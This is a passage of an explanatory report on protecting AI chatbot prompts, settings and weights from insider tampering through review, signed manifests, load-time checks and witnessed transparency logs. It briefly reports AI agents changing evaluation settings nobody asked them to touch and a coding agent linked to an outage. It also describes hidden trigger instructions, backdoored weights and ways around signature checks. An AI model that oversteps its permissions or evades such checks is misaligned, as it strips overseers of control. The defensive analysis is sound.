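Two employees who cooperate can satisfy every condition for approval. SLSA states that it does not currently address collusion, reviewers who approve without reading, or changes that trick a careful reviewer. It suggests using more reviewers or more senior ones to counter collusion, but warns of diminishing returns. NIST's catalog recommends rotating approval duties among staff. Choosing the reviewer at random has a similar effect. If 20 people are eligible and one is an accomplice, a proposal has a 5% chance of reaching that person. An insider who can quietly withdraw and resubmit a proposal would have a better than 50%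 chance of reaching the accomplice within 14 tries, so the repository should keep withdrawn proposals and flag repeated ones.

### How often reviewers miss harmful changes

Honest reviewers also miss a lot. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarizes an earlier experiment in which several developers reviewed code and overlooked a common, easily detected vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit). When the experimenters told additional developers that the code contained a vulnerability, a significant portion found it.

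In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested how much reviewers' instructions affect whether they find vulnerabilities. Their online experiment had 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the change and its vulnerabilities.

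If the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find the vulnerability, at most one in eight found it without the instruction, since no probability can exceed 100%. If the figure is instead a ratio of odds, a common measure in such experiments, that share may have been higher. Either way, approval from a colleague who wasn't told what to look for is weak evidence that a change is safe.

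These experiments used program code, and reviewing prompts may be easier or harder. A reviewer should notice a plain instruction to favor one party. But a reviewer could easily accept an instruction to prefer sources "free of partisan funding" as good practice, even if it excluded most critics of one party's tax plan. Reviewers also can't tell what a model will do with an instruction just by reading it, as Anthropic found with its limit on message length.

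The results of Braz and colleagues suggest that an easy way to improve review is to ask every reviewer one direct question, such as whether the new text could change answers about a particular person, party or company. Adding reviewers may help less than it seems. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of bad changes would together catch 51% if they worked independently, but each may read less carefully because they expect the other to read carefully.

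A company can also test its reviewers by planting harmless imitations of bad edits among the real proposals and counting how many they approve. The release program would have to block the planted edits even when a reviewer approves them. Anthropic's test with planted commands was similar, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend the same kind of test for the filters that screen training data.

### When AI writes the change

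Two-person review relies on one person writing a change and another reading it. At AI companies, an AI model now often writes the change. As Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. If an engineer asks a coding agent for a change and then approves the result, it may look as if a reviewer checked an author's work, but only one person was involved.

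SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent fairly clearly cannot be one of the two. Either the engineer who directed the agent counts as the author and a colleague reviews the change, or two other people review it. If the agent has its own account and the engineer can approve what it proposes, the engineer can push a change through alone, as an insider with two accounts could.

SLSA lets an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, for example so that a program can move code between repositories. However, the specification's threat analysis recommends review by two people even for changes that robots write. The definition of a trusted robot probably excludes most coding agents, because it requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. The definition does not mention instructions, but one engineer's request can determine what an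 agent writes, so exempting the agent would in practice exempt the engineer too.

An AI reviewer is a valuable addition to two people but a poor replacement for one of them. It reads every line and does not get tired, and in Anthropic's test the automatic check caught far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. NIST's draft would allow an AI system to serve as the reviewer, since organizations may choose tools over people. But an insider who can edit the AI reviewer's instructions can tell it to ignore a certain kind of change, so its prompt belongs in the inventory with the others. The proposed text might also contain a hidden message to the reviewer. And if the same model wrote the change, it may overlook its own mistakes.

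After a disruption in December 2025, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" but, as The Stack pointed out, did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The disruption affected a cost-tracking service in one of the 39 regions of Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times, as relayed by The Decoder, linked it to Amazon's coding agent Kiro. The newspaper reported that Amazon treated such AI tools as extensions of the engineers operating them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second approval normally required. Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the disruption to a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual action.

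Under either explanation, the permissions were too broad, and a second approval could have stopped the change whether a person or an agent started it. An agent can also change settings that nobody asked it to touch. OpenAI has said, for example, that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026. If each agent had its own account that could propose changes but not approve or release them, its edits would fall under the same approval rule as everyone else's.

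## Signing prompts, configurations and weights and checking them at load time

The server that answers users works from its own copy of the prompt. Someone with access to that server, or to the storage it reads from, could alter the copy after two people have approved the prompt in the repository. A scheduled comparison would find the change only at its next run. Engineers can shorten that delay by making the server check every file as it loads and refuse to start if any file differs from the approved version.

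### From approved file to running server

The release program hashes every file the service will load. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, adds a version number and signs the manifest with a private key. The server receives the files, the manifest and the signature. Before loading anything, it checks the signature with the public key, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

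*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing one manifest for the whole model instead of each file separately. With separate signatures, a server has to fetch and check many more signatures, and files from different releases can get mixed. An insider could then pair new weights with last year's filter settings, and every signature would still be valid.

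The table shows a small manifest for a hypothetical chatbot, with shortened, invented hashes. The insider has made Edit A, adding one sentence about tax plans to the prompt on the server.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | 4e1b…c7 | a930…5f | Mismatch |
| Tool list, with permitted sites | 71d8…0a | 71d8…0a | Match |
| Sampling settings | c25f…91 | c25f…91 | Match |
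| Weights, part 1 | 08ae…3d | 08ae…3d | Match |
| Weights, part 2 | f6b4…e2 | f6b4…e2 | Match |

The signature check passes because the manifest is unchanged, but the prompt's hash doesn't match the one in the manifest, so the server doesn't start. If the insider also writes the new hash into the manifest, all five files match but the signature check fails, so the insider would need a new signature to pass both checks.

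Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested this kind of comparison on open models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They changed one of six listed components at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the retrieval sources. The comparison flagged every altered deployment, identified the altered component and passed every clean deployment. It also flagged a harmless rewording of the prompt that changed none of the model's decisions, so a person still has to judge each mismatch.

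The server should also refuse to start if any file is extra or missing. *BadEngram* (2026), which describes an attack on models that keep some learned information in a separate memory table, includes a checker that does this. The attack altered six arrays of weights that control how the model uses the table but did not change the table, so hashing only the table would have missed the attack. The checker passed the original model and flagged exactly those six arrays in the altered one.

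### in-toto, Sigstore and OpenSSF model signing

Engineers can use the existing file formats of in-toto, an open-source framework for signed statements about each step in producing software. A statement names a file, gives its hash and records information such as which program made it and from what inputs. A training job might sign a statement about the finished weights, and a conversion program might sign another that names those weights as its input. If an insider swaps the file between the two steps, the input hash in the second statement will not match the hash in the first. SLSA uses the same format for its records, as in its draft on *dependency provenance*.

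Sigstore is a set of tools and services that ties a signature to an identity, so developers don't have to guard a private key for years. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The developer's computer creates a new key pair, and the developer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that links the public key to that account. After signing the file's hash and recording the signature in Sigstore's public log, the developer no longer needs the private key.

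An automated release program can also sign under its own identity. On GitHub, that identity includes the repository, the release script and the branch, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) shows. A server can therefore accept only manifests signed by the release script on the protected branch. If an engineer signs an edited prompt from a laptop, the server rejects it because the signature, though genuine, is under a personal account.

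In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) formalized the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which applies these methods to AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Signers can use Sigstore, company certificates or ordinary keys. A company could put its prompts and sampling settings in the same signed folder, although the published examples are about models.

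NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all its own models in the NGC Catalog, its download site, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's Kaggle, which also hosts models, experimented with signing them automatically at upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used that site's older signing method. These examples all concern models that people download, so readers can infer little from them about whether the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude or Grok check signatures on their own servers.

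### The cost of hashing large weight files

A computer can hash a prompt almost instantly, but it takes longer to hash a large model. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed several open models on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1 second |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167 seconds |
| Falcon-180B | 334 GB | 266 seconds |
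| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 seconds (32 minutes) |

Signing added about half a second, and checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. The time jumps between the first two rows because the larger model did not fit in memory, so the machine had to read much more from disk. A server that has just started may not have the small model in memory either, so one second is probably optimistic.

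To speed up hashing, the software splits large files into chunks (1 GB by default) and hashes them in parallel. It then joins the chunk hashes end to end and hashes the result: H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)). Changing one byte changes the hash of its chunk and therefore the final hash.

Half an hour is a minor delay for a model release, but it would be a problem for a company that needed extra servers during a rush. The delay also makes it impractical to hash the largest model every 15 minutes. A loading program has to read the file anyway, so it can save time by hashing each chunk as it reads. This is also safer, because an insider has no chance to swap the file between the check and the load. CoSAI similarly advises checking immediately before the model goes from disk into memory.

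### Prompts that change with every request

The manifest above covers a prompt stored as a fixed file, but many services assemble a new prompt for each message from a template, the date, notes about the user and an experimental variant. Suppose staff have written three templates with four variants of each, or 12 versions in all. Once the program adds dates, names and earlier messages, almost every final prompt is unique, so nobody can approve all the hashes in advance.

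The company can instead sign the parts that staff write, the code that joins them and the rules that assign users to variants. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes signing separate segments of a prompt and having a gateway reject any prompt with invalid or missing signatures before it reaches the model. The model does not check signatures because it processes text probabilistically and could produce a wrong result. A gateway like this would stop Edit A if the insider could not get the new sentence signed.

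It would stop Edit B for the same reason if the insider wrote a new variant. The insider might instead send 1% of users a prompt that reviewers had approved only for internal testing. Every segment would then have a valid signature, and the service would catch the edit only if it also checked the assignment rules.

The text that fills a template's blanks is harder to protect. If the template includes notes about the user, someone with access to the notes database could add "prefers favorable coverage of this party's tax plan" to every account, and the template and code would still match their signatures. The assembly program can require a date field to contain a date, but no such simple rule exists for free text.

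Another approach is to record a hash of the final text for every request. *A2AS* (2025) proposes hashing each prompt's content together with its origin and other details, so that engineers can log valid prompts and reject corrupted ones. This can reveal a change made after the hashing, but not the biased sentence if it was already in the text.

These hashes are most useful in an investigation. If the service also records the template version, variant, date and user notes, an investigator can rebuild the text and hash it. If the two hashes differ, the model received different text. The investigator can't rebuild the text if the user has since deleted the notes, because the hash alone doesn't reveal what they contained.

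The update that xAI blamed for adding retired instructions to Grok's input in July 2025 would have been hard to detect with either method. If the company had approved and signed it, the signatures would have been valid. Rebuilding a prompt with the same software would have produced the same bad text and a matching hash.

A separate hash of the staff-written text, without user data, would have been more useful. In the example above, that hash should always be one of 12 known values, so the service could block any other value or raise an alert. The service would have to compute the hash after all the programs that can add text have run.

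A company could use both signatures to block unapproved prompts, configurations and weights before they reach users, and hashes to help investigators reconstruct what happened. It would still need to protect the stored hashes from the insiders who might make unauthorized edits.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) goes further, proposing that the service sign every answer together with hashes of the request and the weights. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system did this. The document is an individual proposal, not an internet standard. Its sample deployment record has fields for the weights and the hardware but none for the system prompt, so a service that copied the sample could still give validly signed answers after Edit A.

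### Replacing the whole model

Hashes work especially well against Edit C, because a fine-tuned copy has different hashes even if it behaves normally. Banerjee and Aarne favor checksums against such swaps, and suggest signing checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and verifying where the weights came from at each stage of development. They are less worried about crude changes to the weights. Setting many weights to zero leaves obvious zeros, and adding random noise makes the model perform much worse than its records predict, while a carefully trained substitute might show neither sign.

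The defense depends on a trustworthy reference hash, which doesn't exist during training because the weights keep changing. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. It also considers a further signature at publication worthwhile. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. A company that signed only at that point could be signing a model that an insider had already changed.

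Legitimate conversions cause a similar problem. Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. The converted files have different hashes from the files researchers tested, and an insider could substitute a tampered copy at this step. Sharif proposes a signed record that links the two hashes and lists the rounding errors in each layer, since unusually large errors may indicate tampering. A second team could also repeat the conversion and compare hashes, if the software gives identical output each time.

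### Ways around the check

A manifest protects only what it lists. Su and colleagues changed two settings that their manifest left out, and every listed hash still matched. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes the choice of words more random, changed 33% of one model's outputs. Adding an instruction through the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, changed 78%.

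Su and colleagues then hid an instruction in the chat template that took effect only when a user's message contained a trigger. The model made the same decisions as before on the ordinary tests, but it gave harmful answers to 86% of 58 triggered questions. The hash check caught a similar instruction in the system prompt, which the manifest listed, unlike the chat template. They recommend hashing the chat template or the complete prompt.

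The manifest may also not include Edit D. If administrators choose the permitted sites in another company's web console, the server may have no file to hash, and the scheduled comparison would have to cover those settings instead.

Instruction files for coding agents are easy to overlook too. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and 58% had only one saved version in their history. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, November 2026) described software that persistently altered the trusted instructions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex so that ordinary greetings triggered an advertisement.

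A signature can also be valid on a harmful file. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents handed each other signed lists of requirements. The experimenters corrupted 129 lists before signing, and all 129 signatures passed verification. Giving each agent its own signing key instead of a shared one made no difference. Google (2025) similarly says that its own model signing guarantees a model only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

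An insider who can use the signing key can approve their own edits. Madatha's system for protecting agent instructions uses one secret key both to sign a list of file hashes and to check the signature. By default, programs running under the same user account can read that key, so an insider with access to the account could change a file and sign the updated list. Madatha presents the signature as a way to detect accidental or automated corruption, which is a more modest aim than detecting insider edits.

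Companies can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. Sharif's proposal stores a long-lived root key this way and uses it to authorize each model family's keys, which last for months. Keys for signing answers last only days or weeks. The module makes the key harder to steal, but it will still sign whatever an authorized account submits. The company should let only the release program request signatures, or make the server require signatures from two people with separate keys.

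An insider without a signing key might still get around the check by adding a personal account to the server's list of trusted signers, or by starting the service with the check turned off. Changes to the signer list and to the setting that controls the check therefore need the same two-person approval as changes to the prompt. An insider could also bring back an old manifest, because its signature stays valid after the company retires the prompt. The server can prevent this by rejecting any version older than the current one. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) instead proposes giving signed manifests for individual tool requests an expiry time and rejecting them after it passes.

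Someone may also make a change after the server has passed its check, which *BadEngram* lists among the attacks its checker would miss. Many services can load a new prompt or feature flag without restarting. If these reloads skip the check, an insider can wait for a clean start and then change the prompt. Checking every reload would prevent this, but an administrator who can write directly to the server's memory could still alter the prompt or weights. Hashing the files on disk again would not detect that change because the files would be the same, and hardware proof of what the server loaded at startup might not detect it either.

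## Recording changes in a log that insiders cannot rewrite

A check at load time can stop an unapproved file, but an investigator who hears in September that the chatbot gave slanted answers in March needs an audit log, a record of which account changed what and when. An ordinary audit log is a file or database table, and an administrator of the system that stores it can often edit it, delete old entries or turn logging off.

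In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a New York technology company, used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. To hide the theft, he changed how long the company's systems kept their logs and renamed session files so that coworkers appeared responsible. He then worked on the team repairing the damage.

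Giving the log to a separate team makes tampering harder, but that team's administrators could still rewrite it. Engineers can instead build the log so that anyone who saved a short fingerprint of it can detect a later rewrite.

### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

Suppose a company's log has four entries. Entry d₁ records a new system prompt, d₂ a change to a filter, d₃ the sentence about tax plans from Edit A, and d₄ a new routing rule. In a hash chain, the hash for each entry also covers the hash before it:

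hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)

As before, H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ joins data end to end. If an insider later replaces d₃ with something harmless, h₃ changes and so does h₄. The insider can recompute the whole chain, so an auditor needs a previously saved value, such as the old h₄, to notice the change.

A hash chain is also slow to check. To confirm that d₃ belongs to a log of a million entries, a reader has to fetch every later entry and recompute the hashes up to the newest one.

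A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until only one hash remains. That last hash is the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the version that logs of web certificates use. For the four entries it looks like this:

| Hash | Formula | Entries it covers |
|---|---|---|
| L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ | Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ dᵢ) | One each |
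| P | H(0x01 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂) | 1 and 2 |
| Q | H(0x01 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄) | 3 and 4 |
| R₄ (the root) | H(0x01 ‖ P ‖ Q) | All four |

The byte 0x00 marks a hash of an entry, and 0x01 marks a hash of two other hashes. Without these bytes, a dishonest operator could present a joined pair of hashes as an entry. When the number of entries n is not a power of two, the left branch takes the first k entries, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. The tree for the first three entries therefore has the root R₃ = H(0x01 ‖ P ‖ L₃).

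### The two proofs

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For d₃, the proof is two hashes, L₄ and P. A reader who has d₃ computes L₃ from it, combines L₃ with L₄ to get Q, then combines P with Q and compares the result with the root. If d₃ differs from the logged entry, the result will not match the root.

The proof contains at most one hash for each level of the tree, which is log₂ n rounded up for a log of n entries. For a million entries, log₂ n is about 19.9, so the proof contains at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Doubling the log to two million entries adds at most one more hash.

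A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose an auditor saved R₃ yesterday and the log now has the root R₄. The log's operator sends the hashes P, L₃ and L₄. The auditor makes two calculations.

1. H(0x01 ‖ P ‖ L₃) must equal the saved root, R₃.
2. H(0x01 ‖ P ‖ H(0x01 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)) must equal the new root, R₄.

If an insider rewrote d₂ overnight, L₂ and P changed as well. Sending the new P makes the first calculation fail, and sending the old P makes the second fail. For a log of n entries, Laurie and colleagues give the maximum size of this proof as log₂ n, rounded up, plus one hash. For a million entries that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. An insider can still add entries, but can't change, remove or reorder old ones without failing the check.

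### Witnesses

The operator regularly signs a checkpoint, a short statement of the log's name, its number of entries and its root. An insider who controls the signing key could keep two logs, giving the servers one that includes the entry for Edit A and the auditors one that omits it. Both would produce valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that different readers can receive different versions of a log, so they have to trust its operator.

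Witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness is an independent party that stores the last checkpoint it saw and signs the next one only if it comes with a valid consistency proof. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, readers can require signatures from several witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

One witness is not enough because its signature shows only that nobody has presented it with a conflicting version of the log, as developers of the open-source log Sigsum explained on their mailing list. Suppose readers require signatures from three of the same five witnesses. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, and a single dishonest witness could be enough to split the log. If readers require four signatures, three witnesses would have to sign both versions. A Sigsum developer added in another message that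 the servers and the people watching the log must rely on the same witnesses, or the operator could show each group a different version.

Witnesses do not judge a log's entries, so other people must read the log to do that. For example, a witness to a log of device software can't tell whether the software is legitimate, as Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* notes. Because witnesses don't judge entries, the same witnesses can serve almost any log, and they don't need to see confidential entries. An August 2026 draft at the IETF, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards, describes an organization that keeps its log on its own machines and sends outsiders only the checkpoints.

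### How Certificate Transparency exposed a false google.com certificate

The best evidence that such logs work comes from the web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. A browser trusts many authorities, so a mistake at one can endanger sites that never dealt with it. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue.

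On September 14, 2015, Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorized. An authority logs a pre-certificate before it issues the final certificate. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the pre-certificate in two logs, one run by Google and the other by the authority DigiCert. Symantec's staff had created it during an internal test. Google blocked it in Chrome and published its account four days after Thawte issued it.

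Symantec dismissed several employees for issuing unauthorized Google certificates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs*. In its own investigation, the company counted 23 test certificates for domains belonging to Google, Opera and three other organizations. Slashdot's *Google Threatens Action Against Symantec After Botched Investigation* reports that Google quickly found others that Symantec had missed. If the only record had been an ordinary audit log inside Symantec, Google would have had to trust the company's count.

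The discovery was possible because Chrome had required authorities to log this type of certificate, called Extended Validation, since January of that year, and because Google was reading the logs. An unlogged certificate would not have received the full benefits of Extended Validation in Chrome. Major browsers now require logging more widely, and many reject a certificate without signed evidence from at least two logs.

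Both conditions failed in a more recent case. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a public Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses. Fina logged them, but Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of them only in September 2025. Cloudflare runs a monitoring service for customers, but its system did not raise alerts for certificates tied to numerical addresses. The company also had too many routine certificates for staff to review by hand, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains. Most programs that use the lookup service do not require certificates to be logged, so Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. It found no evidence of misuse.

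Cloudflare later reduced the number of unnecessary alerts it sent customers, one of whom had complained of so many about normal renewals that "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Yang and Nakarikanti's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* explains that Cloudflare's ordering system now records a hash of each new public key before the certificate reaches any log. The alerting system looks up that hash and emails the customer only if it finds no match.

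### Rekor and SCITT

Engineers have since built similar logs for software. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, stores each signed file's hash and information about the signer, then returns an inclusion proof that the developer can keep with the file. The current design, Rekor v2, takes a few seconds to respond because it adds entries in batches, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. Sigstore released Rekor v2 without built-in witnesses but planned to add them soon.

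Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed recording model signatures in Rekor so that people who download a model can check whether they have the same version as everyone else. A thief who signs a bad file with a stolen account still gets a valid entry, but anyone watching that account's log entries can see it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes rekor-monitor, a program that checks that nobody has altered old entries and alerts developers when someone unexpectedly uses their identity.

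SCITT, which stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, is a more general design. The IETF published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, divide the work among several parties:

- An issuer signs a statement about a file, such as "we approved this version for release."
- A transparency service checks the signature and any other entry rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof.
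- A relying party, which could be a server about to load the file, checks the receipt.
- An auditor replays the log to confirm that the service followed its rules.

The service must also record its own entry rules in the log, so an administrator who briefly dropped the requirement for two approvals would leave a permanent record of doing so. The standard lets each operator choose those rules, and an operator may accept every properly signed statement. A receipt shows only that the issuer made the statement, which may be false.

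### A log for prompts and configurations

A company could build its log with either Rekor's software or a SCITT service. Valsorda needed fewer than 500 lines of code to add this kind of log to a working key server, which helps people find each other's encryption keys. Deciding what each entry should contain is probably harder than the programming.

| Field | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Salted hash of the signed manifest | Fixes the exact prompt, settings and weights without publishing them |
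| Service and component | Routes the alert to the staff responsible |
| Number of the entry it replaces | Reveals gaps and the return of an old prompt |
| Author and approvers, under pseudonyms | Shows whether two people took part |
| Share of users, assignment rule and end date | Covers Edit B, where the main prompt stays the same |
| Normal or emergency route | Starts the deadline for review after an emergency |
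| Time and the release program's signature | Ties the entry to an approved release |

Only the release program should be able to write entries. Engineers would propose changes in the repository as before, and the log service would reject any entry that lacked two approvers, unless the program marked that entry as an emergency. A separate team would run the log, and most of the witnesses would be outside the company, since anyone can witness a log without being able to write to it.

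Someone must also read the entries. Blauzvern's *The Architecture of Accountability* illustrates this with a log of lunches kept for a nutritionist. The people who write and rely on the log are easy to name, but Blauzvern puts question marks where the verifier should be. A company's prompt log could have the same gap if the security team assumed that product managers were checking it, and the product managers assumed that the security team was.

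Each component should therefore have a named owner who receives an alert for any entry that does not match an approved change. Cloudflare's filter works this way. If all legitimate changes match, an unmatched entry will stand out. But an insider who can add a false approval to the repository can prevent the alert, so an outside auditor should also check a random sample of matched entries with the people who supposedly approved them.

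*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), an individual's draft standard for logging requests that an AI system refuses, requires the system to log each request before evaluating whether it is safe, then log exactly one outcome. A request without an outcome shows that something is missing. A company could apply the same rule to releases by having the release program log each change before sending it out and having the servers log what they load. A logged change that no server loads might be a failed release, but a server loading a change that the release program never logged would call for an investigation.

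### Committing to a secret prompt

Many companies don't want to publish their prompts, which may contain unreleased product plans or instructions for resisting misuse. They could publish only a prompt's hash, but outsiders may still be able to guess the text. Someone who has a leaked copy of last month's prompt could add a suspected sentence, hash the result and compare it with the published hash. A computer can test a million guesses in well under a minute. Kamimura warns of the same attack on logged hashes of users' prompts.

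To prevent this, the company adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret. For a prompt p and a 32-byte salt r, it publishes:

C = H(r ‖ p)

An outsider can't test a guess at the prompt without the salt r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The company can't later claim that it used a different prompt, because finding another prompt and salt with the same hash would require breaking SHA-256. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment. The company can also commit to a whole manifest this way, but separate commitments for the prompt, the filters and the tools would let it reveal one without the others. Each commitment needs its own salt.

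Suppose users complain that answers about taxes were slanted in March, and a regulator sends an auditor. The log contains six entries for the prompt that month. The company hands over six prompts with their salts, and the auditor hashes each prompt with its salt and compares the results with the log. The company can't leave out a version, because the log fixes the number of entries. It also can't remove a sentence about tax plans from the fourth prompt, because the hash would no longer match. The auditor can then read the six prompts without showing them to anyone else.

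This works only if the company keeps the texts and salts. If an insider deletes a prompt and its salt, nobody can open the log entry, so the auditor learns that something is missing but not what it was. Storing an encrypted copy with an outside party is safer, as is treating any entry the company can't open as a failed audit.

Even commitments reveal some information. Birkholz and colleagues note that people can sometimes infer the order in which a company built and signed its files from the records around them. Competitors might infer from a burst of entries in a prompt log that a launch is near. To reduce this risk, the company could publish entries a day late or show them only to auditors, while still sending checkpoints to witnesses immediately. Users would then have to wait longer to learn of a suspicious change or rely on the auditors to report it.

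### Servers must refuse unlogged files

A log reveals only the changes that someone records in it. If an insider adds a sentence directly to the live prompt without logging it, the log's proofs remain valid and the witnesses continue to sign. Kamimura's draft states this limit for AI systems that bypass logging. The remedy, from Birkholz and colleagues, is for relying parties to reject statements that have no receipt from a service they trust.

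Before a chatbot's server loads a prompt, a setting or a set of weights, it requires the signed manifest, the salt, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint with enough witness signatures. It checks them all and does not load the file if anything is missing. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* describes an experimental system with a similar rule, which lets a language model's tool run only after the system has verified the request's signature and logged the request in a Merkle tree.

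With that rule in place, an insider making Edit A must either log the new sentence, which creates a permanent entry and probably an alert, or skip the log and have the server reject the prompt. The same applies to Edits B and C if the manifest covers the assignment rules and the weights. Edit D, made in another company's web console, would escape the manifest, and would also escape the log unless the console's changes were recorded there too.

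An inclusion proof, like a signature, stays valid after the company retires a prompt, so the server must also check that no later log entry has replaced that prompt.

Requiring a log entry makes the service depend on the log. Sigstore's documentation gives a 99.5% availability target for its public Rekor server, which would allow about three and a half hours of downtime a month. During an outage, staff could not release a new prompt to replace a harmful one. They could go back to a version that the servers already hold with its proof, if the rule against old prompts allows it.

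Enforcement is harder for a chatbot than for web certificates. Most certificates come from companies that don't make browsers, so a certificate authority's employees can't switch off the check in everyone's browser. An AI company runs both the release program and the servers, and an engineer with enough access to a server could remove the check. Users can't see whether the check is running. To convince them that it is, the company would need evidence from the hardware showing which software the servers had loaded.

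### What AI companies publish

As of December 2026, no AI company appears to run a public log of this kind for its prompts, although several publish related records. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that xAI regularly published the full prompts for its Grok products on GitHub, including the reply bot's. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not do the same for their frontier systems. The institute's July edition reported that Anthropic had published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and had promised to log changes to them. The published prompts did not cover customers who use the model through their own software, and they left out some tool descriptions.

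In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat systems, which conflicts with the institute's account of xAI. Either way, published text gives less assurance than a witnessed log. A GitHub repository comes closer than a web page because Git includes the previous version's hash in each new version, forming a hash chain. The owner can still replace the history, and only people who kept an older copy could prove it.

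Existing logs at AI companies mostly cover software. Apple keeps a public log of the software on its private AI servers. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system for analyzing how people use AI features. In that system, users' devices can check that the server code managing the encryption keys appears in Rekor. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the log Google uses for programs in Private AI Compute, a service that runs models on Google's servers. One NVIDIA project records signed statements about its software in Rekor v2 by default, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. If a logged program reads its prompt from a separate database, an insider can change the prompt without changing the program's hash.

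## Checking that the running service uses the approved files

Users and regulators can't run a company's scheduled comparison themselves, and an insider who controls the servers might falsify the result, so they need other evidence of what the service has loaded.

### Published prompts

As of June 2026, only xAI and Anthropic, among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published the system prompts of their deployed chatbots. Some of the other seven reveal prompts for coding tools. Willison's collection *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes OpenAI's instructions for Codex and links to Mistral's Vibe, whose prompts anyone can read in its source code.

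xAI's repository includes the prompts for Grok's website and X, as well as text that the company inserts when customers use Grok through its API, the interface for outside software. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish. A user who lets Claude search for analyses of two tax plans therefore can't read the exact instructions behind the answer.

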